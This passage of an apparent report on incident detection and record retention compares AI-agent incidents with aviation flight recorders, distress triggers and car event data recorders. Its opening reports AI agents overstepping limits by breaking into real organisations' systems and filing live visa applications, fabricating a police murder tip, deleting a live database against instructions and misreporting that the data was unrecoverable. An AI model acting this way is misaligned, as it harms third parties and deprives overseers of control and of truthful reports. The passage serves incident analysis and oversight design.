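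Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in full, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. This cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators checked samples by hand but acknowledge that they had to trust much of the analysis without verifying it.

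### Anthropic's searches of old runs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

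Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could find them because it generally stores the transcripts of such tests. If it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, those from April would have been gone by the time it looked.

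The reasoning traces again showed differences between cases that looked alike from outside. One model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Another considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A third concluded that its target was real and stopped. These cases call for different corrections, although Anthropic cautions against drawing general conclusions from three incidents.

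A wider search of about 481 million transcripts in September brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Both searches missed a different type of failure, which had occurred in tests where the models were supposed to use live websites. Anthropic disclosed those failures on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

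In one incident, a model submitted 20 visa applications to the live State Department site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, and that the government had processed none of them when the error was discovered. A prompt review of the May run would have left about three months to prevent the August applications.

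In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic's instructions prohibited "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms.

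The model submitted the tip on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam, and no one followed it up. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had held a copy for more than two months but had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had written it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

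### Three kinds of delay

The time between an incident and a warning to the people affected has three parts. Detection ends when someone in the responsible organisation notices the problem. Escalation ends when the news reaches people with the authority to act. Notification ends when the organisation tells those affected. The published dates allow rough measurements:

| Incident | Detection | Internal escalation | Notification |
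|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | 9 days | Same day | Same day |
| Anthropic's models enter real organisations' systems, from April | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Same day | 3 days for the organisations it could reach |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip, 18 July | 72 days | At most 11 days, including notification | At most 11 days after detection |

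The OpenAI row leaves out the most serious delay. A team saw the message board around 26 May, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders of the incident response still didn't know it was important. They understood its importance by 20 July at the latest, when responders shut the board down. Escalation therefore took between 41 and 55 days, and the break-in happened during that time.

At Anthropic, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents, so faster internal reporting would have made little difference. Regular transcript searches or automatic alerts might have helped. At OpenAI, more alerts would not have been enough, because staff had already decided not to act on one. The figures don't show whether a company met a legal deadline, which depends on whether the law required a report.

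A 14-day retention window would have covered the nine days it took OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face, but even a 30-day window would have been too short for the April runs and the false tip. Detection probably takes longer for incidents in general, since these figures cover only the ones that somebody eventually found.

### Incidents in ordinary use

Records of failures among paying customers are much thinner. One of the best-known failures involved Replit's coding agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application when it deleted the live database, despite his instructions to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it.

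The agent's account of its own actions was therefore wrong on the point that mattered most to its user, and Replit's backup was better evidence than the agent's statements. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Public knowledge of the incident still comes largely from Lemkin's screenshots of the conversation. These do not include the model's exact input or the scaffolding's logs, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the instruction to stop was still in the model's context when it deleted the data.

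The cases from testing do not show how often customers' agents do similar things, because the companies had switched off safeguards that their products normally use. OpenAI found afterwards that its production instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

These incidents also make investigation look easier than it usually is. OpenAI and Anthropic had the models and the raw reasoning traces, and they could search huge numbers of old runs. The furniture maker has only its own part of the record. Hugging Face's experience is more typical in this respect, because it was an ordinary company running its normal service and had to piece the attack together from its own logs and whatever it could recover elsewhere.

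Detection times may not carry over either. Lemkin discovered the deletion himself because he was working on the application. A false entry in a supplier register could remain there until someone happens to check it.

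## How does aviation decide which flight data to examine and which to send at once?

Airlines use flight data monitoring software to search ordinary flights for departures from normal flying. They don't need those results within the hour, but a few events are more urgent because the aircraft may be about to crash somewhere remote. When one of these events occurs, equipment on newer airliners immediately transmits the aircraft's position. The two systems use many of the same measurements but set very different limits for them.

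### From the recorder to a change in procedure

An airliner's flight data recorder sits in a crash-resistant case. For aircraft built after August 2002, US rules require it to store 88 parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. Data is awkward to retrieve from that case, so airlines usually also fit a quick access recorder, which stores much the same data on a removable card or sends it over a wireless link after landing.

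Software then searches each flight for events. The US guidance document *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (the US name for flight data monitoring, usually shortened to FOQA) defines an event as a condition in which "predetermined values of aircraft parameters are measured". In practice an event definition combines a parameter, a limit, a duration and a severity level. An event of severity *k* occurs when

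*x(t) > Lₖ* for at least *d* seconds

where *x* is the parameter, *Lₖ* is the limit for that level and *d* is the duration. The definition usually applies only in one phase of flight, such as the approach. The duration stops a single gust or a bad reading from counting as an event.

*Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022), from a forum of European operators called EOFDM, gives airlines a ready-made list of nearly 90 precursors, which are conditions that can lead to an accident. The forum started from four types of accident (running off the runway, losing control, flying into the ground under control, and colliding in mid-air) and worked back to signs that a recorder could pick up. Where possible, it chose parameters that the mandatory recorder already stores, so that most airlines could use the list without new equipment.

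An analyst checks what the software finds. In the presentation *FDA Limits*, Airbus safety manager Paul Dubois (2016) calls the software very powerful but warns that analysts must know its limits to understand its output. For instance, a recorder that samples a value once a second can miss a peak that lasts half a second.

Once the analyst has removed the false alarms, the airline looks for trends. More flights produce more events, so the airline tracks a rate, such as events per 1,000 landings. If the rate is high for one airport or one type of aircraft, the airline looks for the cause, makes a change and checks whether the rate falls.

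### An unstable approach

Suppose an airline requires its aircraft to be settled by 1,000 feet above the runway, flying no more than 20 knots above the target speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. Otherwise, the pilots must abandon the landing and go around. Many airlines use similar limits.

The usual descent path slopes at 3 degrees. The rate of descent in feet a minute is about 101 times the ground speed in knots, multiplied by the tangent of the slope. At 140 knots that comes to around 740 feet a minute, so the limit leaves a reasonable margin for wind and small corrections. The airline might define the event like this:

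| Part of the definition | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Rate of descent |
| Phase of flight | Between 1,000 feet and 50 feet above the runway |
| Duration | At least 3 seconds |
| Low severity | Over 1,000 feet a minute |
| Medium severity | Over 1,200 feet a minute |
| High severity | Over 1,500 feet a minute |

An aircraft descends through 900 feet at 1,250 feet a minute and holds that rate for six seconds, so the software marks a medium-severity event. The analyst replays the approach and finds that the aircraft was also 24 knots too fast and that the pilots landed anyway, so the event is genuine.

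A flight can set off an event for a high rate of descent even when nothing is wrong. At London City Airport the descent path slopes at 5.5 degrees, and an aircraft following it exactly at 120 knots descends at about 1,170 feet a minute. Every normal landing there would set off the event, so the airline needs a separate limit for that airport. Weather can also change what an event means. Sometimes only the crew knows the explanation, and the analyst may contact them only through someone who is allowed to identify them under the airline's agreement with its pilots.

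Over the next few months the airline counts 12 such events in 600 landings at one airport. At its rate elsewhere, 5 per 1,000, it would expect 3. If the airport were no different from the others, a count of 12 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The airline finds that air traffic controllers there keep arriving aircraft high until late, so pilots have to descend steeply. It asks for an earlier descent and warns its pilots in the meantime. Disciplining the first crew would not have solved the problem, and European law requires these programmes to be non-punitive.

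### How well does monitoring work?

A 1993 Flight Safety Foundation study called flight data monitoring one of the most powerful safety tools available, as quoted in the foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). The EU requires airlines to have it to be licensed to operate aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kilograms.

Measuring the benefit is much harder. If a fatal accident happened once every five million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect one every 25 years, so it could not learn from its own accident record whether monitoring had helped. It can measure whether unstable approaches become rarer after a change, but the rate might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad few months, and fewer unstable approaches do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Airlines also improved their training, aircraft and navigation over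 the same decades. The case for monitoring therefore depends largely on expert judgement and on individual problems it has uncovered.

EOFDM notes that flight data can alert an airline to an event that the crew did not notice and so never reported.

Monitoring can also miss problems. After a serious incident at take-off involving an Airbus A340 in 2017, the French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the incident was only the visible part of a wider problem, the journalist Thierry Dubois reports in *Airbus A340 Pilots Waste Safety Margin At Takeoff, BEA Says*. The BEA supported flight data monitoring but concluded that the analysis had to improve. A general weakness of event definitions is that they count only flights that cross a limit, so they miss a whole fleet drifting towards the limit without crossing it. Analysts can catch this by plotting a value for every flight,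 and the European guidance includes such charts for several aircraft types.

Software also cannot count an event that nobody has defined, and before 2009 the industry had misunderstood one such hazard.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and at 02:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea.

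Nobody on the ground realised at first that the aircraft had crashed. It was out of radar range, radio contact in the area was often poor, and each control centre expected another to raise any problem. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) puts the first emergency alerts between 08:22 and 09:09, more than six hours after the crash. Searchers found the first floating wreckage after five days but did not recover the recorders for 23 months.

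In its last five minutes, the aircraft automatically sent a position and about two dozen maintenance messages (Werfelman, 2012, *Narrowing the Search*). The messages showed that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but they were meant to help mechanics prepare for repairs and did not record how the pilots responded. Investigators needed the recorders to establish that one of the copilots had pulled the nose up and that the crew had never recognised that the aircraft was stalling (its wings had lost much of their lift).

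The recorders carried underwater beacons. Searchers can usually detect such beacons only within about two nautical miles, according to the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2025), a group that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Searchers never identified the signal in the Air France search or after Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014.

During the search, the BEA set up an international working group on protecting flight data and finding wreckage. The group considered longer-lasting beacons, recorders that eject before a crash, and sending data by satellite. It then studied whether an aircraft could detect an emergency reliably enough for triggered transmission to work.

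### The 2011 study

The working group reported in March 2011, while the recorders were still on the seabed. It had tested possible triggers on recordings from accidents, incidents and normal flights. A draft from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Specification for In-Flight Event Detection and Triggering Criteria* (2015), lists the 44 accidents and 24 incidents in the group's database. In 19 of the accidents the crew lost control, and in another 13 they flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. The rest included icing, fires, equipment failures and mid-air collisions.

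The draft gives two example sets of criteria for airliners. One is more sensitive than the other:

| Sign of an emergency | More sensitive set | Less sensitive set |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | Over 50°, or over 45° and changing by more than 10° a second | Over 60°, or over 45° and increasing by more than 10° a second |
| Nose angle | Above 30° or below −20°; lower limits if it is changing quickly | The same |
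| Stall | Stall warning | The same |
| Vertical speed | Over 9,000 feet a minute | Over 10,000 feet a minute |
| Sideways acceleration | Over 0.25 g | Over 0.4 g |
| Closeness to the ground | Any ground proximity warning or alert | Only the instruction to pull up |

The more sensitive set also specifies a persistence time, which is how long a condition must last before it triggers a transmission. This is one or two seconds for most conditions and ten seconds for a few, such as a warning of low cabin pressure. The bank rule in the less sensitive set ignores a fast roll back towards level flight, since that probably means the pilots are recovering.

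These limits are far beyond those for routine monitoring. The airline in the earlier example wants to examine a descent of 1,000 feet a minute near the runway, while a distress trigger based on vertical speed activates only at 9,000. An analyst can discard a false alarm from routine monitoring the next day, but a false distress signal might send rescuers out to sea, and repeated ones would teach them to ignore the system.

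The working group found that criteria based on a few parameters could detect all the accidents and incidents in the database. According to EUROCAE, the group could also adjust these criteria to produce "close to no" false alarms, which aviation calls nuisance triggers.

These results are impressive but less conclusive than they sound. Even if the 68 recordings had been a random sample that the group had never seen, detecting all of them would be compatible with missing about 4% of future emergencies. But the group was able to refine its criteria on the same recordings, so performance on new accidents could be worse.

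The false alarm rate is even harder to establish, because emergencies are so rare. If a trigger never fires in *n* normal flights, its false alarm rate could still be as high as roughly *3/n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 flights without a false alarm, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which would produce 300 false distress signals a day across the world's 100,000 daily flights. Showing that a trigger is good enough takes data from a very large number of ordinary flights, which airlines get from flight data monitoring.

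### Would it have worked for Air France 447?

A trigger also has to fire early enough. The warning time is the time left between the trigger and the impact:

*T = t(impact) − t(condition begins) − persistence time*

For Air France 447 it would probably have been more than three minutes. The BEA found that the aircraft left its safe flight envelope (the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly normally) less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning began before that and at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the draft criterion requires only one second.

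The accident is also a good argument for using several criteria. At the last reading, the nose was 16.2 degrees up and the aircraft was banking 5.3 degrees, neither of which would have triggered a transmission. The stall warning was unreliable because the computers switched it off whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. But the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute, which exceeds the limit in both sets of criteria.

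Other accidents would leave less time. An aircraft flying into a mountain in cloud may have a normal speed, a level attitude and working engines until it hits. The software can detect the danger only by comparing the flight path with the ground ahead, and the warning may come seconds before impact.

Even a short warning can shrink the search area. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles in a minute, so if its last known position is a minute old, the wreckage should be within a circle of about 200 square nautical miles. If the position is five minutes old, the circle has 25 times the area. The BEA concluded that emergency beacons activated in flight could locate wreckage to within 5 kilometres. Werfelman reports that searchers in Antarctica in 2010 found a crashed helicopter 500 metres from the last position its tracking system had sent.

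### From the study to the rules

The BEA recommended making triggered transmission mandatory for passenger flights over the sea and remote areas. In February 2016, EUROCAE published a standard based on this idea, ED-237, *MASPS for Criteria to Detect In-Flight Aircraft Distress Events*. It covers the logic that starts and cancels a transmission. It does not specify how the aircraft transmits or require it to send its full flight data, because the purpose is to find the accident site.

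The 2015 draft set out five scenarios that every system should detect:

- an attitude from which the aircraft is unlikely to recover
- an abnormal speed
- a dangerous approach to the ground
- a loss of thrust from all engines
- an attempt to disable the detection system, or a failure that does so, during the flight

Manufacturers can choose the exact limits for each type of aircraft and add their own scenarios. The last scenario on the list is useful against deliberate interference, because switching off the trigger also starts a transmission. Only the mechanism that started a transmission can stop it.

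The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, requires large new aircraft in distress to transmit, at least once a minute, information from which the operator can determine their position. After three extensions, the EU's version took effect in January 2025, more than fifteen years after the Air France crash. It applies to aircraft with airworthiness certificates issued from 2024. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee lists Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Australia among the other countries that have adopted or aligned with the ICAO standards. Manufacturers already sell compliant aircraft.

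The US is following later, under a May 2024 law covering airliners that are built from January 2028 and fly far over water. The law gave the FAA until November 2025 to write the detailed rules. The committee considered this timetable impossible for new technology and advised the FAA to accept systems that already meet the European rules.

### Sending the recording itself

An aircraft's position helps rescuers find it but does not explain why it crashed. A separate ICAO standard on the timely recovery of flight data covers newly designed types of large aircraft. An airline could meet it by carrying a recorder that ejects before a crash and floats, or by transmitting the data.

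When a trigger causes an aircraft to transmit flight data, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, wants everything from the trigger to the end of the flight, plus as much as possible from before the trigger, according to ITU's *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*. The earlier data is important because the cause often occurs before the trigger. On Air France 447, a recording that began with the stall would have left out the loss of airspeed readings that led to it.

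Sending old and new data together requires a fast connection. If the recorder produces *r* bits a second, the system has saved *B* seconds of earlier data, and *T* seconds remain before impact, the connection must carry

*R = r(B + T) / T*

A modern flight recorder can produce about 12,300 bits a second. Sending the previous 20 minutes of data along with the new data takes about 260,000 bits a second if there is a minute left to transmit, and about 1.5 million if there are only ten seconds. With continuous streaming there is no backlog to send, so each aircraft needs only a modest connection. But ITU notes that continuous streaming creates the largest total demand for bandwidth, because every aircraft transmits all the time.

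Commercial systems of this kind existed by 2012. Werfelman describes one that the software, pilots or ground staff could activate, so people could start the transmission if the automatic criteria failed.

The rules are further behind. The US law applies to newly built aircraft of existing designs, while ICAO's standard applies only to new designs. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants Congress to adopt ICAO's narrower scope or allow more time, with no requirement before the end of 2036. It did not expect the technical standards until the last quarter of 2026, and estimated that designing, certifying and installing the equipment would then take about ten years. It warned that ejectable recorders would be the only practical option on the present timetable.

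### The voice recordings that nobody saved

Airliners also carry a cockpit voice recorder, which is a rolling buffer. For years the US standard was two hours of audio. The recorder keeps running while the aircraft has power, so someone has to cut the recorder's power to save a conversation before new audio overwrites it.

A crash usually stops the recorder, so the last two hours of a fatal flight tend to survive if searchers can find it. After a near miss, the aircraft lands with the power still on, and the recorder keeps running and soon overwrites the dangerous moment.

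Even when a crew detects an event quickly, the recording can be lost if someone has to remember to preserve it. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway and descended towards four waiting airliners before climbing away. By the time senior managers understood how serious it was, the aircraft had flown again and its voice recorder had overwritten the cockpit conversation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Everyone on board knew at once that something was badly wrong, and the pilots landed safely, but nobody disconnected the voice recorder in time and investigators lost that recording too.

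Regulators responded by requiring cockpit voice recorders to keep more audio. ICAO's standard has called for 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2022. The US followed on 2 February 2026 with the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* reports that the change is meant to stop aircraft recording over critical audio. The rule covers airline aircraft built from 16 May 2025, with later dates for some other types, according to an FAA notice. The 2024 law also requires airlines to fit the longer recorders to their existing aircraft.

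A longer-duration recorder costs much less to install in a new aircraft than in an existing one. In its 2023 proposal, the FAA estimated the extra cost for 43,470 aircraft built over the next 20 years at $196 million, or about $4,500 each. It estimated that replacing the recorders in about 29,650 existing aircraft would cost $25,000 each, or $741 million, before labour and time out of service. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee thinks the replacement estimate is too low. It found recorders priced at up to $45,000, and some older aircraft may also need a new audio unit with a list price of up to $200,000.

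A 25-hour recorder gives people longer to save the audio from an incident, but they still have to save it before it is overwritten. If an aircraft has power for 16 hours a day, the audio lasts about a day and a half. That would probably have been long enough to save the Alaska Airlines recording, but it would not help an airline that discovers a problem in its weekly review of flight data.

### What carries over to AI agents

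The gap between aviation's limits for examining data and for sending it supports setting a lower threshold for preserving an agent's records than for reporting an event. The voice recorder cases strongly support preserving those records automatically. When an agent makes a mistake and then finishes its task, it keeps running and new data replaces the old, as happens when an aircraft lands safely after a near miss.

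Agents also need a buffer of earlier activity, for the same reason as in the NTSB's proposal. If the furniture maker's software began saving data only when the agent placed the payment order, it would miss the failed register lookup eight seconds earlier. Saving the previous hour is much easier than transmitting it from a falling aircraft, because text takes up little space and a wrong payment shouldn't damage the firm's server.

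The flight recorder on Air France 447 did not store some of the readings shown to the pilot in the right-hand seat, and the BEA had difficulty reconstructing what the crew had seen. It asked for a camera pointed at the instruments. The equivalent record for an agent is the exact input the model received, which is easier to save and does not require filming anyone.

Aviation's limits do not carry over to AI agents. An airliner has a fixed set of measurements with known units, and the laws of physics are the same on every flight. No passenger flight needs a 60-degree bank. An agent's activity consists mostly of text and tool calls, and the same action can be right in one task and disastrous in another. Deleting 500 files may be what the user asked for, and paying a new account is normal when a firm has just found a new supplier.

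Some agents have fixed boundaries, such as the furniture maker's €10,000 limit or a list of approved accounts. Software can check these as easily as it checks a bank angle. But a company chooses them for a particular job, so they are more like the special limit for London City than the universal limits in ED-237. Each deployer would have to set its own and keep them up to date.

Many harmful runs may also stay inside every such limit. The closest parallel in the BEA's database is the group of 13 aircraft that flew into the ground while under control. Their speed and attitude could look normal, and comparing their position with the terrain revealed the danger. Likewise, an agent's payment may have the right amount, timing and format, and be recognisable as wrong only by comparison with the supplier register. If the register is unavailable, as it was on the Monday of the wrong payment, a trigger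 that relies on it needs to treat the missing result as a warning.

Testing would be harder too. The BEA had recordings from 44 accidents, supplied by official investigators, and aircraft of one type behave much alike for decades. A developer can change an agent's behaviour overnight with a new model, and a false alarm rate measured on the old model may no longer apply. An agent with enough access may also be able to alter its own log, whereas an altimeter works independently of the pilots. Outside investigators found falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts, a problem with no real counterpart in the flights the BEA used to test its criteria.

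## What do crash recorder rules for cars fix in advance?

The US rules on event data recorders set exact numbers in law, while aviation rules leave many limits to the airline or the manufacturer. A small hatchback and a pickup truck must therefore save the same basic data, in the same format, after the same size of jolt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued the rules in 2006 as Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover light vehicles built since September 2012.

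Part 563 does not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but any that do must follow the whole specification. NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new light vehicles already had one, according to its December 2024 rule, *Event Data Recorders*.

### A jolt of 8 km/h

While the car is running, the recorder keeps overwriting a temporary memory, which is a rolling buffer. It copies the data to permanent memory when one of two things happens, according to the text of Part 563 that CustomsMobile reproduces:

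- the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds
- an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys

The first trigger applies to changes in speed along the length of the car, and to sideways changes if the recorder measures them. A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is an average deceleration of about 1.5 g. An ordinary car braking as hard as it can on a dry road decelerates at about 1 g, which changes its speed by 5.3 km/h in that time. Braking alone therefore does not set off the recorder, but hitting a large pothole or a kerb might.

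The recorder also needs a moment to count from, called time zero. In many cars this is the start of the first 20-millisecond interval in which the speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h. That is a much smaller change than the trigger requires, so the saved data includes the beginning of the impact.

### Fifteen fields

Every recorder must save 15 items of data. For cars on sale in 2026, the requirements are:

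| Data | Period covered | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator position, brake on or off | 5 seconds before time zero | 2 a second |
| Driver's seat belt, airbag warning lamp | 1 second before | One |
| Change in speed during the crash | Up to 250 milliseconds after | 100 a second |
| Largest change in speed, and when it occurred | Up to 300 milliseconds after | One each |
| When each front airbag deployed | During the crash | One each |
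| Number of impacts, and time between them | Impacts up to 5 seconds apart | One each |
| Number of times the recorder had been powered up | At the crash and at download | One each |
| Whether the file is complete | After the other data | One |

Part 563 also sets how precise the data must be. For example, recorders must give the car's speed to within 1 km/h and the change in speed to within 10%. Recording steering angle, anti-lock braking and the front passenger's seat belt is optional, but a manufacturer that does so must use the prescribed format. The definition of a recorder's data excludes sound and video.

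Suppose a car runs off the road on a bend and hits a tree. The recorder might show that the car was travelling at 94 km/h five seconds earlier, that the driver lifted off the accelerator and braked only in the last second, and that the seat belt was fastened. An investigator could compare these data directly with data from another make of car. But the recording would not show whether the driver had fallen asleep or had swerved to avoid a deer.

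### Keeping the data and reading it

If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock that event's data so that later events cannot overwrite it. The recorder also keeps up to two events that don't deploy an airbag, but the manufacturer can choose whether a new one replaces an old one or goes unrecorded when there is no empty space left. A driver who has several minor collisions could therefore lose the data from either the first or the last, depending on the make of car.

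The data must also survive the standard front and side crash tests and remain readable for at least 10 days afterwards. Accelerator and brake data are exempt, presumably because laboratories tow the test cars into the barrier with the engine off. The tests therefore check the memory and its power supply but only partly check the data on the driver's actions.

Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale within 90 days of the car's first sale. This lets police and independent researchers read the data without relying on the manufacturer, although under US law the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee and access by others is restricted. Downloading the data leaves the original unchanged.

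### From 5 seconds to 20

In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study how much data investigators need from before a crash. NHTSA found that five seconds of data was often too little for crashes at junctions or those in which a car left the road. At 50 km/h, a car covers 69 metres in five seconds, so the data may begin after the driver has passed the relevant stop sign or traffic light.

Sampling twice a second can also miss brief actions. A 0.3-second press of the brake has a 40% chance of falling entirely between two samples.

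The December 2024 rule therefore extended the recorded period before a crash to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate to 10 samples a second. Each of the three driving fields will have about 200 samples instead of 10. NHTSA estimates that 20 seconds can capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing a junction.

The original compliance date was September 2027, but manufacturers objected that they would have to redesign their hardware. If a crash cuts off the car's electricity, the recorder needs enough stored power to copy 20 seconds of data out of its temporary memory, which may require larger capacitors and a different circuit board. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change and phased it in:

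| Vehicles built from | Share of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| September 2028 | 25% |
| September 2029 | 50% |
| September 2030 | 75% |
| September 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and argued that most recorders needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 for a car that needs new software and $2.20 for one that needs new hardware.

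Manufacturers had a strong bargaining position because recorders are voluntary. Their trade association warned that some manufacturers might switch off their recorders until they could redesign them, and NHTSA accepted that a rushed deadline could leave investigators with less data. NHTSA also could not estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save, because the data helps only if someone later uses it to improve a car or a safety rule.

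### What the trigger misses

The 8 km/h threshold works well for collisions between cars, but it can miss a fatal collision with a pedestrian. If a car of mass *M* hits a stationary person of mass *m* and they briefly move together, the car's speed changes by

*Δv = v × m / (M + m)*

where *v* is the car's speed before the impact. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by about 2.4 km/h. Even if the driver is braking at 1 g, the total change over 150 milliseconds is about 7.7 km/h, which is still below the threshold. If no airbag deploys either, the recorder need not save anything. The collision could easily kill the pedestrian, but the trigger measures what happens to the car.

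Heavy lorries have a similar problem, because a 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary car at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h. The transport consultancy TRL (2022) suggested using active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, to trigger recorders in heavy vehicles, especially for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the international rule for car recorders, uses the same 8 km/h threshold, but the recorder must also save data when the car activates a system that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that springs up to cushion the impact. This helps only if the car has such a system and the system detects the person.

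Unlike the US, the EU has made recorders compulsory, in new types of car and van since July 2022 and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The European Commission has set the tests that recorders must pass for approval, and a 2024 Commission regulation did the same for heavy vehicles. Because recorders are compulsory, a manufacturer cannot respond to a stricter EU rule by switching them off.

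In April 2026, an international working group proposed amendments that would make recorders capture more collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and more interventions by safety systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that automatic emergency braking would become its own trigger, with separate categories for pedestrians, bicycles and motor vehicles, and that the recorder would look back 240 seconds for warnings that the driver was distracted. Emergency braking could then produce a record of a near miss. The transition would run from 2031 to 2033, so most cars on the road would lack the new triggers for many years.

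More sensitive triggers fill the memory faster. A separate proposal for heavy vehicles deals with this in two stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs. After one of the triggers, the recorder would hold the data only in temporary memory, then save it permanently if another trigger followed or someone switched the vehicle off.

### Who was driving?

A conventional recorder can show that a car braked but not whether a person or the software applied the brakes. None of the fields in Part 563 covers driving automation.

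UN rules for automated driving fill this gap with a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane by themselves on motorways, requires the device to log each time the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date and time. The device logs these events on every trip, whether or not there is a crash, and overwrites the oldest entries when its memory is full.

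Suppose a car signals its driver to take over at 14:05:10, the driver takes the wheel at 14:05:18, and the car crashes at 14:05:20. A conventional recorder might show only late braking. The second log shows that the driver took eight seconds to respond and had two seconds left to avoid the crash. Investigators would still need the manufacturer's own data to learn why the software issued the request and what it had detected on the road.

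The US has no equivalent requirement. An engineering group urged NHTSA to adopt a technical standard for these logs in the 2026 rule, but NHTSA considered this outside the rule's scope. NHTSA is taking part in UN negotiations on a global regulation for automated driving that may include the logs. If the US votes for the regulation, NHTSA must begin a separate process to consider adopting it.

### When automation requires a report

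The US requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to about a hundred named manufacturers and operators. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for.

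A crash on a public road can be reportable if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch it on during that period also counts. The current thresholds are:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
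| Airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

The five calendar days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can be an unverified allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. A company that later learns something materially different about a serious crash must update its report by the 15th of the following month. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

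Under the 30-second rule, a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back just before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the figure as allowing for the handover and for drivers' confusion about whether the automation is on. Changing the figure would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

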